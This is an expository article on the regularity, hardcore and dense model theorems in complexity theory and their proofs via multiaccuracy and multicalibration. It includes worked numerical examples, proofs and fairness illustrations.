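# Regularity, hardcore and dense model theorems, and their proofs from multicalibration

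## Predictors, bounded tests and indistinguishability

Several theorems in computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, show that a complicated object can be replaced by a simple one that no test from some limited class can distinguish from it. The complicated object is usually a function, which may be arbitrarily hard to compute, and the simple one need not match it input by input. The most general of these theorems is the regularity lemma, which Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009). Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma (1995) shows that every function that is somewhat hard to compute on average has a sizeable set of inputs on which its values look like coin flips. The dense model theorem shows that certain very sparse sets can be replaced by large ones that pass the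 same tests. It came from number theory, where Ben Green and Terence Tao used it to prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions.

Multicalibration, a condition from research on algorithmic fairness, gives one proof of the regularity lemma, the hardcore lemma and the dense model theorem. It requires a risk score to mean the same thing in each of many overlapping groups of people. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, showed that it strengthens the regularity lemma and yields stronger forms of the other two.

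### Randomized functions and circuit size

The inputs form a finite set, such as all strings of n bits or the files of all patients in a hospital. For simplicity, we assume that every input is equally likely, though the theorems hold for other distributions too. The target is a function g with values between 0 and 1, where g(x) is the probability that the input x receives the label 1 rather than 0. Such a function represents a randomized yes/no function that draws a label each time it receives an input. If g takes only the values 0 and 1, the input determines the label. A predictor is a function h, also with values between 0 and 1, used in place of g. The literature often calls it a simulator when the focus is on its size.

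Size here means the number of gates in a circuit, a network of logic gates that each compute something like AND or OR on one or two bits. Every function on n bits has a circuit, because a large enough one can store the table of all 2ⁿ answers. We are interested in what circuits much smaller than the table can do. For a predictor built from other functions, it also helps to count its calls to them. If it makes q calls to functions of size s, and the rest of its circuitry has size t, its total size is about t + sq.

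### Tests and their advantage

A test, or distinguisher, is a function f from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1 (some authors allow −1 to 1, which changes only constants). Tests come in a class F, fixed in advance. F might hold all circuits with at most s gates, or all decision trees of a given depth. In the fairness setting it holds one function per group of people, equal to 1 on members and 0 on everybody else. The predictor h is (F, ε)-indistinguishable from g if every f in F satisfies

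|E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over inputs. The left-hand side is the test's advantage, and h fools the test when the advantage is at most ε.

For a test that marks out a group, the condition requires that the number of members with label 1 and the sum of the members' predicted probabilities differ by at most ε times the size of the whole population. Because this allowance depends on the size of the population rather than the group, every predictor satisfies the condition on a group that makes up less than ε of the population. The condition therefore gives such a group no protection.

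The strength of the condition depends on F. If F contained every function, it would contain the test that equals 1 exactly where g(x) > h(x) and the test that equals 1 exactly where g(x) < h(x). Fooling both would force the average distance between g and h to be at most 2ε, so h would closely approximate g. A bounded F may lack these two tests. In that case, as Trevisan and colleagues describe, h may make many mistakes, but the tests in F cannot separate the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low.

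### Two readings of the same condition

We have stated the condition in terms of totals, but it can also be stated as a guessing game, which is closer to what "indistinguishable" suggests. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the game with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives a patient's file and an outcome, which is either the real one or one drawn at random using the program's predicted probability. The board must say which kind of outcome it received.

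Write the board's procedure as A(x, y), equal to 1 if it declares the pair of file x and label y to be real and 0 if not. When the label comes from g, the chance that the board says "real" on input x is

g(x)A(x, 1) + (1 − g(x))A(x, 0) = A(x, 0) + g(x)(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)).

When the label comes from h, the same expression holds with h(x) in place of g(x). Subtracting one from the other cancels the first term and leaves (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))(g(x) − h(x)). So if we set f(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), the board's advantage in the game, averaged over patients, is |E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]|. Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, use this conversion for randomized procedures as well, by averaging A over its coin tosses.

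The conversion also works in reverse. Given a test f, suppose the board says "real" with probability f(x) when the label is 1 and never when it is 0. Then A(x, 1) − A(x, 0) = f(x). The two readings therefore agree, provided F is rich enough to allow the small extra computation needed to get f from A, which is running A twice and subtracting. In this version of the game, the board never sees the prediction h(x). Letting it see h(x) gives a more demanding condition, closely related to multicalibration.

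### An example with 1,000 inputs

Take 1,000 equally likely inputs, each with a fixed label of 0 or 1. They fall into two pieces, A and B.

| Piece | Inputs | Label 1 | Label 0 | Average of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 540 | 60 | 0.9 |
| B | 400 | 200 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1,000 | 740 | 260 | 0.74 |

Every test in F can distinguish inputs in A from inputs in B. Within each piece, however, the tests cannot distinguish the labels from random ones. If a test selects 300 of the inputs in A, about 270 of them will have label 1, as would be expected if the 300 were chosen at random from A.

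The first predictor outputs 0.74 on every input. It gets the overall total right, but the test "is x in A?" detects its error. It predicts 0.74 × 600 = 444 ones in A and there are 540, so the advantage is 96/1,000, or 0.096. The guessing game gives the same figure, because an input from A with label 0 has probability 0.06 in reality and 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.156 under the predictor, a difference of 0.096.

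Now let the predictor output 0.9 on A and 0.5 on B. Its totals are correct on each piece, and no test in F can find a subset of either piece where the labels are distributed differently, so it fools every test in F. It still differs from g on every input, because g is always 0 or 1 and the predictor never is. Its average absolute error is 0.308. The errors cancel within each piece, and the tests cannot separate the overestimates from the underestimates. In A, for example, the predictor is too low by 0.1 on 540 inputs and too high by 0.9 on 60, so the errors total 54 in each direction.

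### Why a fixed label can look random

Labels that involve no chance can still be usefully described as coin flips. Dwork and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose half of all individuals have label 1 and the other half have label 0, with no randomness involved, but no efficient observer can guess an individual's label noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Such an observer can do no better than predict 1/2 for everyone, and would not notice if the labels were replaced by real coin flips.

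A counting argument shows that many such functions exist. Suppose we toss a fair coin once for each string of 100 bits and record the results in a table, which is then fixed. There are about 10³⁰ strings, so the chance that a given circuit agrees with the table on more than 51 per cent of them is smaller than e to the power −10²⁶. There are fewer than 2 to the power 45 million circuits with a million gates, so the chance that any of them agrees with the table this often is still tiny. For almost every table, therefore, no circuit of this size agrees with it on more than 51 per cent of the strings. By the same argument, a biased coin gives labels like those in piece A.

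Such a table might need an astronomically large circuit, but labels can look random without being that hard to compute. Trevisan and colleagues point to functions, drawn from standard hash families, that have almost no correlation with any circuit of size s, yet can be computed exactly by a circuit only moderately larger than s. Whether a label looks random therefore depends on both the label and the observer. The numbers in the 1,000-input example stand for proportions of a domain far too big for any test to store, because a circuit with room for a 1,000-row table could get every label right.

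### Density, hardness and learners

The density of a set is its share of the domain, so piece A has density 0.6. A weighting gives each input a weight between 0 and 1, and its density is the average weight. A weighting that gives weight 1 to all of B and 1/2 to all of A has density 0.7.

A function g with values 0 and 1 is δ-hard for a class if every function in the class disagrees with it on at least a fraction δ of inputs. In the example, the best available strategy is to answer 1 on A and anything on B. This makes 60 errors in A and 200 in B, so g is 0.26-hard, up to the small error allowed by "look random". If a class contains the constants 0 and 1, one of them is right on at least half the inputs, so no function is more than 1/2-hard for that class.

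Hardness and indistinguishability are equivalent when the labels are evenly split, as they are in B. This equivalence is due to Andrew Yao in 1982. With evenly split labels, a test f used as a randomized guess at the label is right with probability 1/2 + 2E[f(x)(g(x) − 1/2)]. So if g is (F, ε)-indistinguishable from the constant 1/2, no test in F can guess the label correctly with probability above 1/2 + 2ε. Conversely, if no test can guess the label better than a coin flip, the labels are indistinguishable from coin flips.

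The last definitions concern finding functions from data. An agnostic learner receives random labelled examples and looks for a hypothesis correlated with the labels, without assuming that any function in F fits them well. For a hypothesis that answers yes or no, the correlation is the fraction of inputs it gets right minus the fraction it gets wrong. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, give the two standard versions:

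- An (α, β)-weak agnostic learner returns, with high probability, a hypothesis with correlation at least β whenever some function in F has correlation at least α. Usually β is smaller than α.
- A strong agnostic learner comes within any chosen ε of the best correlation in F.

In the example the best correlation is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. A strong learner must get close to that, while a (0.4, 0.1)-weak learner may return a hypothesis with correlation only 0.1. These learners matter because finding a test that correlates with a predictor's errors is a learning problem, with the errors in place of the labels.

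### Where the ideas came from

The oldest strand is from graph theory. In the 1970s Endre Szemerédi showed that any large dense graph splits into a bounded number of parts between which the edges look randomly placed, and in the 1990s Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan found a weaker version with a much shorter description. Average-case complexity contributed Yao's equivalence and Impagliazzo's lemma. The number theorists' dense model theorem reached computer science when *Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets* (Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues, 2008) restated it for general families of tests, and a year later the regularity lemma brought the three strands together. The fairness strand began in 2018, when Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced multicalibration and a weaker condition, now called multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy requires only that predictions be right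 on average in each group, and it is equivalent to (F, ε)-indistinguishability. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, and Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan worked out the connection between the fairness strand and the earlier ones in parallel.

### What survival might show

In the 1,000-input example, the predictor that fools every test is also sensible, because 0.9 and 0.5 are the best estimates anyone limited to F could give. But a predictor can fool every test and still predict badly. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings, the label is the last bit, and the tests depend only on the number of ones. Suppose the predictor outputs the first bit. Swapping the first and last bits leaves the number of ones unchanged, so every test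 has an advantage of exactly zero. The two bits are independent, however, so the predictor is right only half the time. For odd n, a majority vote over all the bits is right slightly more often, and it belongs to the class of tests that the predictor fools, because it depends only on the number of ones.

If a predictor survives every test in F, then, what follows about the predictor?

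## The regularity lemma: a simple simulator for every function

The function g itself passes every test, because as a predictor of g it makes no errors. But if g is very hard to compute, it is useless as a stand-in. The regularity lemma guarantees that a small predictor also passes, however complicated g is.

### The statement

Trevisan and colleagues start from a finite set of inputs with any probability distribution on it, a class F of tests with values between 0 and 1, an allowed error ε greater than 0, and any function g with values between 0 and 1. The lemma guarantees a function h, also with values between 0 and 1, that has two properties:

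- h is (F, ε)-indistinguishable from g.
- h has complexity O(1/ε²) relative to F. In other words, we can build h from at most C functions in F, using at most C simple operations (adding, multiplying and comparing with a threshold), where C is at most a constant times 1/ε².

Their main theorem also requires h and g to have the same average, and bounds the complexity only by some power of 1/ε. The sharper 1/ε² bound comes from their second proof. If F contains the constant 1, the average of h is already within ε of the average of g. We can then make the averages equal by mixing a little of the constant 1 into h if its average is too low, or of the constant 0 if it is too high. This moves h by at most ε on average, so the error at most doubles.

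The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the complexity of g. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 bits, F holds all circuits with up to a million gates, and ε is 0.1. The proof below gives an h that makes at most 25 calls to tests, so about 25 million gates are enough, apart from some arithmetic on short numbers. A full table of g would have about 10³⁰ entries. The simulator is larger than the tests it fools, which is unavoidable in general if we fix the size of the tests before choosing g.

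In additive combinatorics, the same result appears as a decomposition of g into a simple part, h, and a remainder, g − h, that has almost no correlation with any test in F.

### Proof by repeated correction

The shortest proof builds h by correcting one error at a time:

1. Set h(x) = 1/2 for every input x.
2. Look for a test f in F with |E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]| > ε. If there is none, stop.
3. If the average in step 2 is positive, h is too low on the inputs that f picks out, so add εf(x) to h(x) for every x. If it is negative, subtract εf(x) instead.
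4. Clip h: replace any value above 1 by 1 and any value below 0 by 0. Go back to step 2.

The loop stops only when no test has an advantage above ε, so the final h fools every test in F. We still have to show that it does stop, and soon. To do this we follow the squared error E[(g(x) − h(x))²], which the literature often calls the energy. Suppose the average in step 2 is positive. Before clipping, the update changes the squared error to

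E[(g − h − εf)²] = E[(g − h)²] − 2εE[f(g − h)] + ε²E[f²].

The middle term subtracts more than 2ε² because f has an advantage above ε, and the last term adds at most ε² because f lies between 0 and 1. The squared error therefore falls by more than ε². The negative case is the same with −f in place of f. Clipping cannot undo this decrease. Since g(x) lies between 0 and 1, moving an out-of-range value to the nearer end of that interval brings it closer to g(x).

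At the start, h(x) is 1/2 and g(x) is at most 1/2 away from it, so the squared error is at most 1/4. The error can never be negative, so the loop makes at most 1/(4ε²) updates, which is 25 for ε = 0.1 and 2,500 for ε = 0.01. To evaluate the final h on an input, we run the tests that the loop used, in order, and repeat the additions and clippings.

If the step size is γ instead of ε, the guaranteed decrease is 2γε − γ². This is largest at γ = ε and reaches zero at γ = 2ε, where an update may overshoot as much as it corrects.

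The argument resembles boosting, a machine learning method that combines many rules, each only slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. Here each test is slightly informative about the remaining errors, and h combines the tests.

### The loop on the 1,000-input example

In the example from the previous section, piece A has 600 inputs, 90 per cent of them with label 1, and piece B has 400 inputs, half of them with label 1. The tests can distinguish A from B but cannot predict labels within either piece. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the loop uses the indicator of A, which equals 1 on A and 0 on B. If the prediction on A is p, this test has advantage 0.6 × (0.9 − p).

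| Updates made | h on A | h on B | Advantage of the test for A | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.160 |

After three updates the advantage is below 0.1 and the loop stops. No other test has a larger advantage, because a test that selects only some of the inputs in A captures only part of the remaining shortfall, and the prediction is already right on B. The squared error fell by 0.042, 0.030 and 0.018, each more than the guaranteed 0.01, so the loop took three updates rather than 25.

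The final prediction on A is 0.8, while the true fraction of ones is 0.9. The prediction corresponds to 480 ones in A, which is 60 fewer than the actual 540 and within the allowance of 100. With ε = 0.01, the loop would make 39 updates and stop at a prediction of 0.89. The squared error would then be close to 0.154, the lowest possible for a predictor that is constant on each piece.

### Clipping once

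Trevisan and colleagues clip differently. They keep an unclipped running sum of all the corrections, and h is the clipped value of that sum. This makes the counting harder, because a correction can change the sum at an input without changing h or the squared error there. For example, if the sum is 1.3 and the next correction is −0.1, the sum drops to 1.2 but h stays at 1. They therefore add a second term to the energy, called the overflow, which at each input is the distance between the sum and h multiplied by the size of h's error. Corrections that leave h unchanged then still reduce the energy by shrinking the overflow.

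Clipping only once, at the end, gives a simpler formula for h. In Dwork and Tankala's version, we start with any chosen function, add ε/2 times a sum of fewer than 2/ε² tests or negatives of tests, and clip the result to get h. The order of the corrections doesn't matter, as it would if we clipped after every step.

In a draft from November 2008, Trevisan and colleagues counted the updates without an energy argument. At each input, they paired steps that raise the prediction to a given level with steps that lower it from that level. The errors at two paired steps nearly cancel, which gives a bound of 8/ε² updates. The same draft has a version without clipping, modelled on Frieze and Kannan's argument for graphs. Its proof is little more than the expansion of the square above. But after 1/ε² steps of size ε, the values of h may be as large as 1/ε, so h can no longer serve as a probability.

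### A second proof, from a game

The other proof uses the min-max theorem of game theory. A builder picks a simple function h with the same average as g. A tester picks a test from F, or the negative of one. The tester's payoff is E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))], and both players may choose at random. By the min-max theorem, one of two things must be true:

- The builder has a mixture of simple functions against which no test earns more than ε/2.
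- The tester has a mixture of tests that earns more than ε/2 against every simple function.

To rule out the second possibility, suppose the tester has such a mixture. We draw on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/ε) tests from it at random and average them. For some draw, this average is close to that of the whole mixture on nearly all inputs. We round that draw's average to multiples of ε/10 and group together the inputs with the same rounded value. When ε is 0.1, this gives at most 201 groups.

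The builder can now win by setting h, on each group, to the average of g over that group. This h is simple because computing it takes only the sampled tests and a short list of averages. The rounded test is constant on each group, and h has the same total as g there, so the tester's payoff is exactly zero. But sampling and rounding reduce the tester's payoff by less than ε/2, so it should still be positive. This contradiction shows that the first possibility must hold.

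The builder therefore has a good mixture of simple functions. Sampling functions from this mixture and averaging them, as before, gives a single h that no test distinguishes from g with an advantage above ε. Its complexity is O((1/ε⁴) log²(1/ε)), because it averages about 1/ε² functions that each use about 1/ε² tests, and both counts also include a factor of log(1/ε).

This bound is weaker than 1/ε², and the proof gives no procedure for finding h. But it does give equal averages from the start, and it shows that no mixture of tests can defeat all simple functions at once. The builder responds to a mixture by averaging g over groups of inputs, the same operation that produces the values v_P in a multicalibrated predictor.

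Trevisan and colleagues point to a third proof, implicit in work on the dense model theorem by Green, Tao and Tamar Ziegler. This proof splits the domain into smaller and smaller pieces, and the complexity of the resulting h is exponential in 1/ε. That is too large for much of complexity theory, where ε often shrinks as the inputs get longer.

### Weak regularity for graphs

The name "regularity" comes from graph theory, and with the right inputs and tests, the lemma gives Frieze and Kannan's theorem about graphs. For a graph with vertex set V, the inputs are the ordered pairs of vertices, and g(u, v) is 1 if an edge joins u and v, and 0 if not. Any two sets of vertices S and T define a test, called a cut, that equals 1 on the pairs with u in S and v in T.

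For a cut, the average of f times g is the number of edges from S to T, divided by |V|². The lemma therefore gives a weighted graph h such that, for all S and T, the total weight from S to T in h differs from the number of edges from S to T in the original graph by at most ε|V|².

The loop builds h from k cuts, where k is at most 1/(4ε²). Each cut involves two sets of vertices, so there are 2k sets in all. Grouping vertices that belong to exactly the same sets gives at most 2²ᵏ groups V₁, V₂, and so on. For each i and j, h is constant on the pairs from Vᵢ to Vⱼ.

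Frieze and Kannan's condition uses the true density of edges between two groups, d(Vᵢ, Vⱼ), in place of the value of h. An argument by Dwork and colleagues shows that the switch costs little. Given S and T, form a random set S′ by including each group as a whole, with probability equal to the share of the group that lies in S. Form T′ from T in the same way, independently. Between whole groups, the density gives the number of edges exactly. So the expected gap between edges and h-weight from S′ to T′ equals the gap between density-weight and h-weight from S to T. The first gap is at most ε|V|² for every choice of S′ and T′, so the second is too. Adding the two errors gives

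|e(S, T) − Σ d(Vᵢ, Vⱼ)|S ∩ Vᵢ||T ∩ Vⱼ|| ≤ 2ε|V|²,

where e(S, T) is the number of edges from S to T and the sum runs over all pairs of groups. This is the weak regularity lemma. The number of groups depends on ε but not on the size of the graph.

In practice the list of cuts is often more useful than the groups. Take a graph with a million vertices and ε = 0.1. A list of 25 cuts consists of 50 sets of vertices, which we can store in 50 million bits, while the graph itself may need 500 billion. The bound on the number of groups is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, which is useless here because a million vertices can't form more than a million groups.

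The lemma is also nearly trivial for sparse graphs. If each of the million vertices has 1,000 neighbours, 10⁹ ordered pairs have an edge, but the allowed error ε|V|² is 10¹¹. A graph with no edges would therefore match the original on every cut to within the allowed error.

Szemerédi's lemma is stronger than the weak version, in which an excess of edges between one pair of groups can cancel a shortage between another. It requires that, for all but a small fraction of the pairs, any large part of Vᵢ and any large part of Vⱼ have almost the same density of edges between them as the whole pair does. This can require far more groups. The general bound on their number is a tower of twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height grows as a power of 1/ε. A tower of height five is already 2 to the power 65,536, and some graphs do need a tower-sized number of groups. Dwork and colleagues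 showed that the weak condition corresponds to multiaccuracy and Szemerédi's to a strict form of multicalibration.

### Random, pseudorandom and easy targets

The lemma covers every g, even one that seems to have no simple simulator, such as a typical table of coin flips from the previous section. No circuit with a million gates matches that table on more than 51 per cent of the strings, so no such circuit, used as a test, has an advantage above about 0.005 against the constant prediction 1/2. With ε = 0.1, the loop therefore stops before its first update, and the simulator is the constant 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 on every string.

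If g were instead equal to 1/2 everywhere, so that each label was a fresh coin flip, the loop would return the same simulator, which would then equal g exactly. The lemma gives the same guarantee in both cases, even though the simulator in the earlier case is as far from g as a constant 1/2 can be.

A pseudorandom function is a harder case. A small circuit computes it from a secret key, and it is designed to prevent anyone without the key from efficiently telling its values from coin flips. Suppose a circuit of 10,000 gates, with the key built in, computes g, and F again holds all circuits with up to a million gates. Then F contains g. As a test against the constant 1/2, g has an advantage of E[g(g − 1/2)], which is about 1/4 because about half the labels are 1. So the constant 1/2 fails as a simulator for g, even though the labels look random to anyone without the key.

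Whether a simulator fools the tests in F depends on how large those tests can be. Circuits of size s cannot predict the hash functions of the previous section, but somewhat larger circuits can compute them. The constant 1/2 is therefore a simulator for these functions that fools all tests of size s, but it fails once F includes the larger circuits.

Suppose that g takes only the values 0 and 1, and that F contains both g and 1 − g. Since h fools the test g, we have E[g(1 − h)] ≤ ε, which bounds how far h falls below 1 on the inputs with label 1. Since h also fools 1 − g, we have E[(1 − g)h] ≤ ε, which bounds how far h rises above 0 on the inputs with label 0. Adding the two bounds gives E[|g − h|] ≤ 2ε, so every simulator approximates g. The existence of a simple simulator is trivial in this case, since we can take h = g, which makes a single call to F.

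### Existence and discovery

The same pseudorandom function shows that a small simulator can exist even if nobody can find it efficiently. The function g with its key built in is a small simulator. But any h that fools all of F lies within an average distance of 2ε from g, so with ε = 0.1 it would predict most of the labels correctly, including those on unseen strings. An efficient method for finding such an h from labelled examples would therefore distinguish g from a table of coin flips, which g is designed to prevent.

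The difficult part of the loop is step 2, finding a violated test. The proof uses only the existence of such a test and doesn't give a method for finding it. We can check every test when F has one for each of a few thousand groups of people, but not when F contains all circuits with a million gates, because the number of candidates may be as large as 2 to the power of tens of millions.

Casacuberta and colleagues distinguish the complexity of evaluating h, which they measure in calls to F, from the complexity of learning it. They note that learning may be hard even when g is in F. Many algorithms in the fairness literature assume an agnostic learner that searches F.

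### Averages and single inputs

The guarantee concerns averages over all inputs, so it does not protect a group that makes up less than ε of the population, and it implies nothing about a single input.

Trevisan and colleagues prove that h does have some accuracy on average. When g takes only the values 0 and 1, the average distance between h and g is at most twice that of the best approximation to g in F, plus an error of order ε.

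The factor of two can occur, as an example from the previous section shows. The label was the last bit of a string, and a predictor that output the first bit fooled every test that depends only on the number of ones. On two-bit strings, that predictor is at average distance 1/2 from the label, while half the number of ones, which is itself one of these tests, is at average distance 1/4.

The lemma also does not determine which simulator we get, because the loop may use any violated test. In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose F contains the constant 1 as well as the test for A. Both start with an advantage of 0.24, because the prediction of 0.5 is already right on B. If the loop uses the constant twice, h becomes 0.7 everywhere. The constant then has an advantage of 0.04 and the test for A has an advantage of 0.12. One more update, using the test for A, raises the prediction on A to 0.8.

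The loop again stops after three updates, but this time h is 0.7 on B, where only half the inputs have label 1. The guarantee holds only for the distribution on which we ran the loop. On that distribution h satisfies it, because h predicts 280 ones in B where there are 200, and the excess of 80 is less than a tenth of the population. If all future inputs came from B, the constant function 1 would have an advantage of 0.2, twice the allowed error.

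## Multiaccuracy, calibration and multicalibration

The last run of the loop ended with a prediction of 0.7 on every input in piece B, although only half of those inputs have label 1. No test in F has an advantage above 0.1 against this predictor, but we can find the error without any test by collecting the inputs with prediction 0.7 and counting their labels. A predictor that passes this check for every value it predicts is calibrated. The fairness literature combines calibration with the tests in F in two ways, one much stronger than the other.

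### Four conditions

Let h be a predictor for g, and let F be a class of tests with values between 0 and 1.

- Multiaccuracy is (F, ε)-indistinguishability under another name: |E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε for every f in F.
- Calibration does not involve F. A predictor is τ-calibrated if E[|E[g(x) | h(x)] − h(x)|] ≤ τ. The inner average is the true rate of label 1 among inputs with the same prediction, so the left-hand side is the average gap between true rate and prediction.
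- Calibrated multiaccuracy requires both of these conditions.
- Multicalibration requires |E[f(x)(g(x) − v) | h(x) = v]| ≤ ε for every f in F and every value v that h takes. In other words, h must be multiaccurate separately on each set of inputs that share a prediction.

If F contains the constant 1, multicalibration implies the other three conditions. Taking f = 1 gives calibration, and averaging over v gives multiaccuracy.

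The table gives the errors of four predictors on the 1,000-input example, where the true rates are 0.9 on A (600 inputs) and 0.5 on B (400 inputs). We assume F contains the constant 1 and the tests for A and for B.

| h on A | h on B | Multiaccuracy error | Calibration error | Multicalibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.096 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
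| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor from the run that stopped at 0.8 on A and 0.5 on B is multiaccurate at ε = 0.1. But 90 per cent of the inputs where it predicts 0.8 have label 1, so it is miscalibrated by 0.1 on 600 of the 1,000 inputs. The constant predictor 0.74 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same prediction to inputs that the tests can easily tell apart.

This second fault can do harm. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) describes a lender that gives every member of a poor community the community's average repayment rate. The score is calibrated on that community, but it shuts out the members who would repay. The paper introduced multicalibration to protect every subgroup that a test in F can identify.

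A predictor can also be calibrated and multiaccurate without being multicalibrated. In one example, half of 400 people are in a group S, and F contains the constant function 1 and the indicator functions of S and its complement.

| | People | Prediction | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In S | 100 | 0.3 | 50 |
| In S | 100 | 0.7 | 50 |
| Outside S | 100 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Outside S | 100 | 0.7 | 90 |

Of the 200 people with the prediction 0.3, 60 have label 1, and of the 200 with the prediction 0.7, 140 do, so the predictor is exactly calibrated. It is also exactly multiaccurate, because the predictions in S add up to 30 + 70 = 100, the true number of ones, and the predictions outside S also add up to the true number there. But within S, half the people have label 1 whichever prediction they received, so the prediction is uninformative there. Multicalibration detects this because it applies the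 test for S separately to the people with each prediction. Among those with the prediction 0.3, S contains 50 ones, while the predictions add up to 30, so the test has an advantage of 20/200, or 0.1.

### The multicalibration theorem

A multicalibrated predictor cuts the domain into pieces, one for each value it takes. Casacuberta and colleagues, in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, therefore state the theorem of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in terms of a partition. For every function g, every class F and all positive ε and γ, there is a partition of the domain with three properties:

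- It has O(1/ε) pieces.
- A small circuit that calls functions in F can find the piece to which an input belongs. Its size is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/γ and the length of the input.
- On every piece P that covers at least a fraction γ of the domain, |E[f(x)(g(x) − v_P) | x in P]| ≤ ε for every f in F, where v_P is the average of g on P.

So on each large piece, the tests cannot distinguish g from a coin with fixed bias v_P.

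The theorem's guarantee does not apply to pieces smaller than γ. Because the number of pieces is bounded, these small pieces together cover at most a fraction O(γ/ε) of the domain, which is negligible if γ is much smaller than ε. Without that bound, we could cut the domain arbitrarily into pieces just smaller than γ, and the theorem would hold trivially because every piece would be exempt.

The allowed error is ε times the size of the piece, so the condition does not limit the error on a group that makes up less than ε of a piece. The original definition measures the error relative to the members of the group who received a given prediction, and it applies to groups that make up at least a fraction γ of the population. If a circuit of size s can decide membership in each group, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues obtain a predictor of size O(s/(α⁴γ)) with error at most α. Dwork and colleagues show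 that the two ways of measuring error agree up to a polynomial change in ε if F is closed under complement.

### The algorithm

We can prove the theorem by running the correction loop from the previous section on one piece at a time. Suppose F contains the constant 1. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 2/ε bins of width ε/2.

1. Set h(x) = 1/2 for every input x.
2. Sort the inputs into pieces according to the bin that contains h(x).
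3. Look for a piece P that covers at least a fraction γ of the domain and a test f with |E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x)) | x in P]| > ε/4. If there is none, go to step 5.
4. On P only, add (ε/4)f(x) to h(x) if the average in step 3 is positive, and subtract it if the average is negative. Clip h to the interval from 0 to 1 and go back to step 2.
5. On each piece, replace h by the average v_P.

By the same calculation as before, each correction lowers the average squared error on P by more than ε²/16. Since P covers at least a fraction γ of the domain, the average squared error over the whole domain falls by more than γε²/16. It starts at 1/4 or less, so there are at most 4/(γε²) corrections. Small pieces need an exemption because correcting one hardly lowers the total error.

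We now check step 5. When the loop stops, the constant test guarantees that the average of h on each large piece is within ε/4 of v_P. Within a piece, h varies by at most ε/2, so h(x) is within 3ε/4 of v_P for every x in the piece. Replacing h by v_P therefore raises a test's advantage on the piece by at most 3ε/4, from at most ε/4 to at most ε.

On the 1,000-input example with ε = 0.1, all the inputs start in one piece. Two corrections with the test for A raise the prediction on A from 0.5 to 0.55 and move A into its own bin. Thirteen more raise the prediction to 0.875, and the loop stops because the remaining error of 0.025 is small enough. Step 5 then sets the prediction to exactly 0.9. The example takes 15 corrections, far fewer than the general bound, which is 400,000 for γ = 0.001, compared with 25 for multiaccuracy.

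A circuit finds which piece a new input belongs to by replaying the corrections in order, applying each one only if the current prediction lies in that correction's bin. This takes at most one call to F per correction. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan give a lower count, O(1/ε²), but *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, by Casacuberta and colleagues, gives a considerably higher figure for known algorithms.

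The loop can start from an existing predictor instead of the constant 1/2. Each correction lowers the squared error, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that we can make any predictor multicalibrated in this way without losing accuracy.

### Splitting and merging

Earlier proofs also cut the domain into pieces on which g looks like a biased coin. One example is the proof of a partition version of the hardcore lemma that Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues published in 2008. These proofs only split pieces, dividing them by the value of a test whenever that test could still predict something about g. Each new test can double the number of pieces, so 25 tests may produce 2²⁵ pieces, about 34 million, and 2,500 tests may produce 2²⁵⁰⁰. A circuit has to store an average for each piece, which causes the exponential complexity mentioned in the previous section. According to Casacuberta and colleagues,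 this complexity seemed inherent in such proofs at the time.

The algorithm above splits pieces too, because a correction moves some of the inputs in a piece to other bins. But it also merges pieces, because two inputs whose predictions fall in the same bin belong to the same piece, even if they got there through different tests. There are only 2/ε bins, so there are at most 2/ε pieces, however many tests the algorithm uses.

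Pieces with nearly the same bias can be merged safely because the condition concerns only the bias of the coin. Suppose g looks like a coin of bias 0.5 on both P and Q. For any test f, the average of f(x)(g(x) − 0.5) over the union of P and Q is a weighted average of its values on P and on Q, so if both are at most ε in absolute value, the average over the union is too. If the two biases differ slightly, merging adds at most that difference to the error. Merging A and B in the example would be a mistake, since their biases are 0.9 and 0.5 and the tests can tell them apart, but the algorithm never merges pieces with such different predictions.

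### When a multiaccurate predictor is useless

Multiaccuracy is easier to achieve than multicalibration, but it isn't always enough for guessing labels, which is a natural use of h. Casacuberta and colleagues proved that the predictions of an h that is multiaccurate with respect to F may not help us guess labels better than a coin flip, even when some test in F has correlation 1/2 with the labels.

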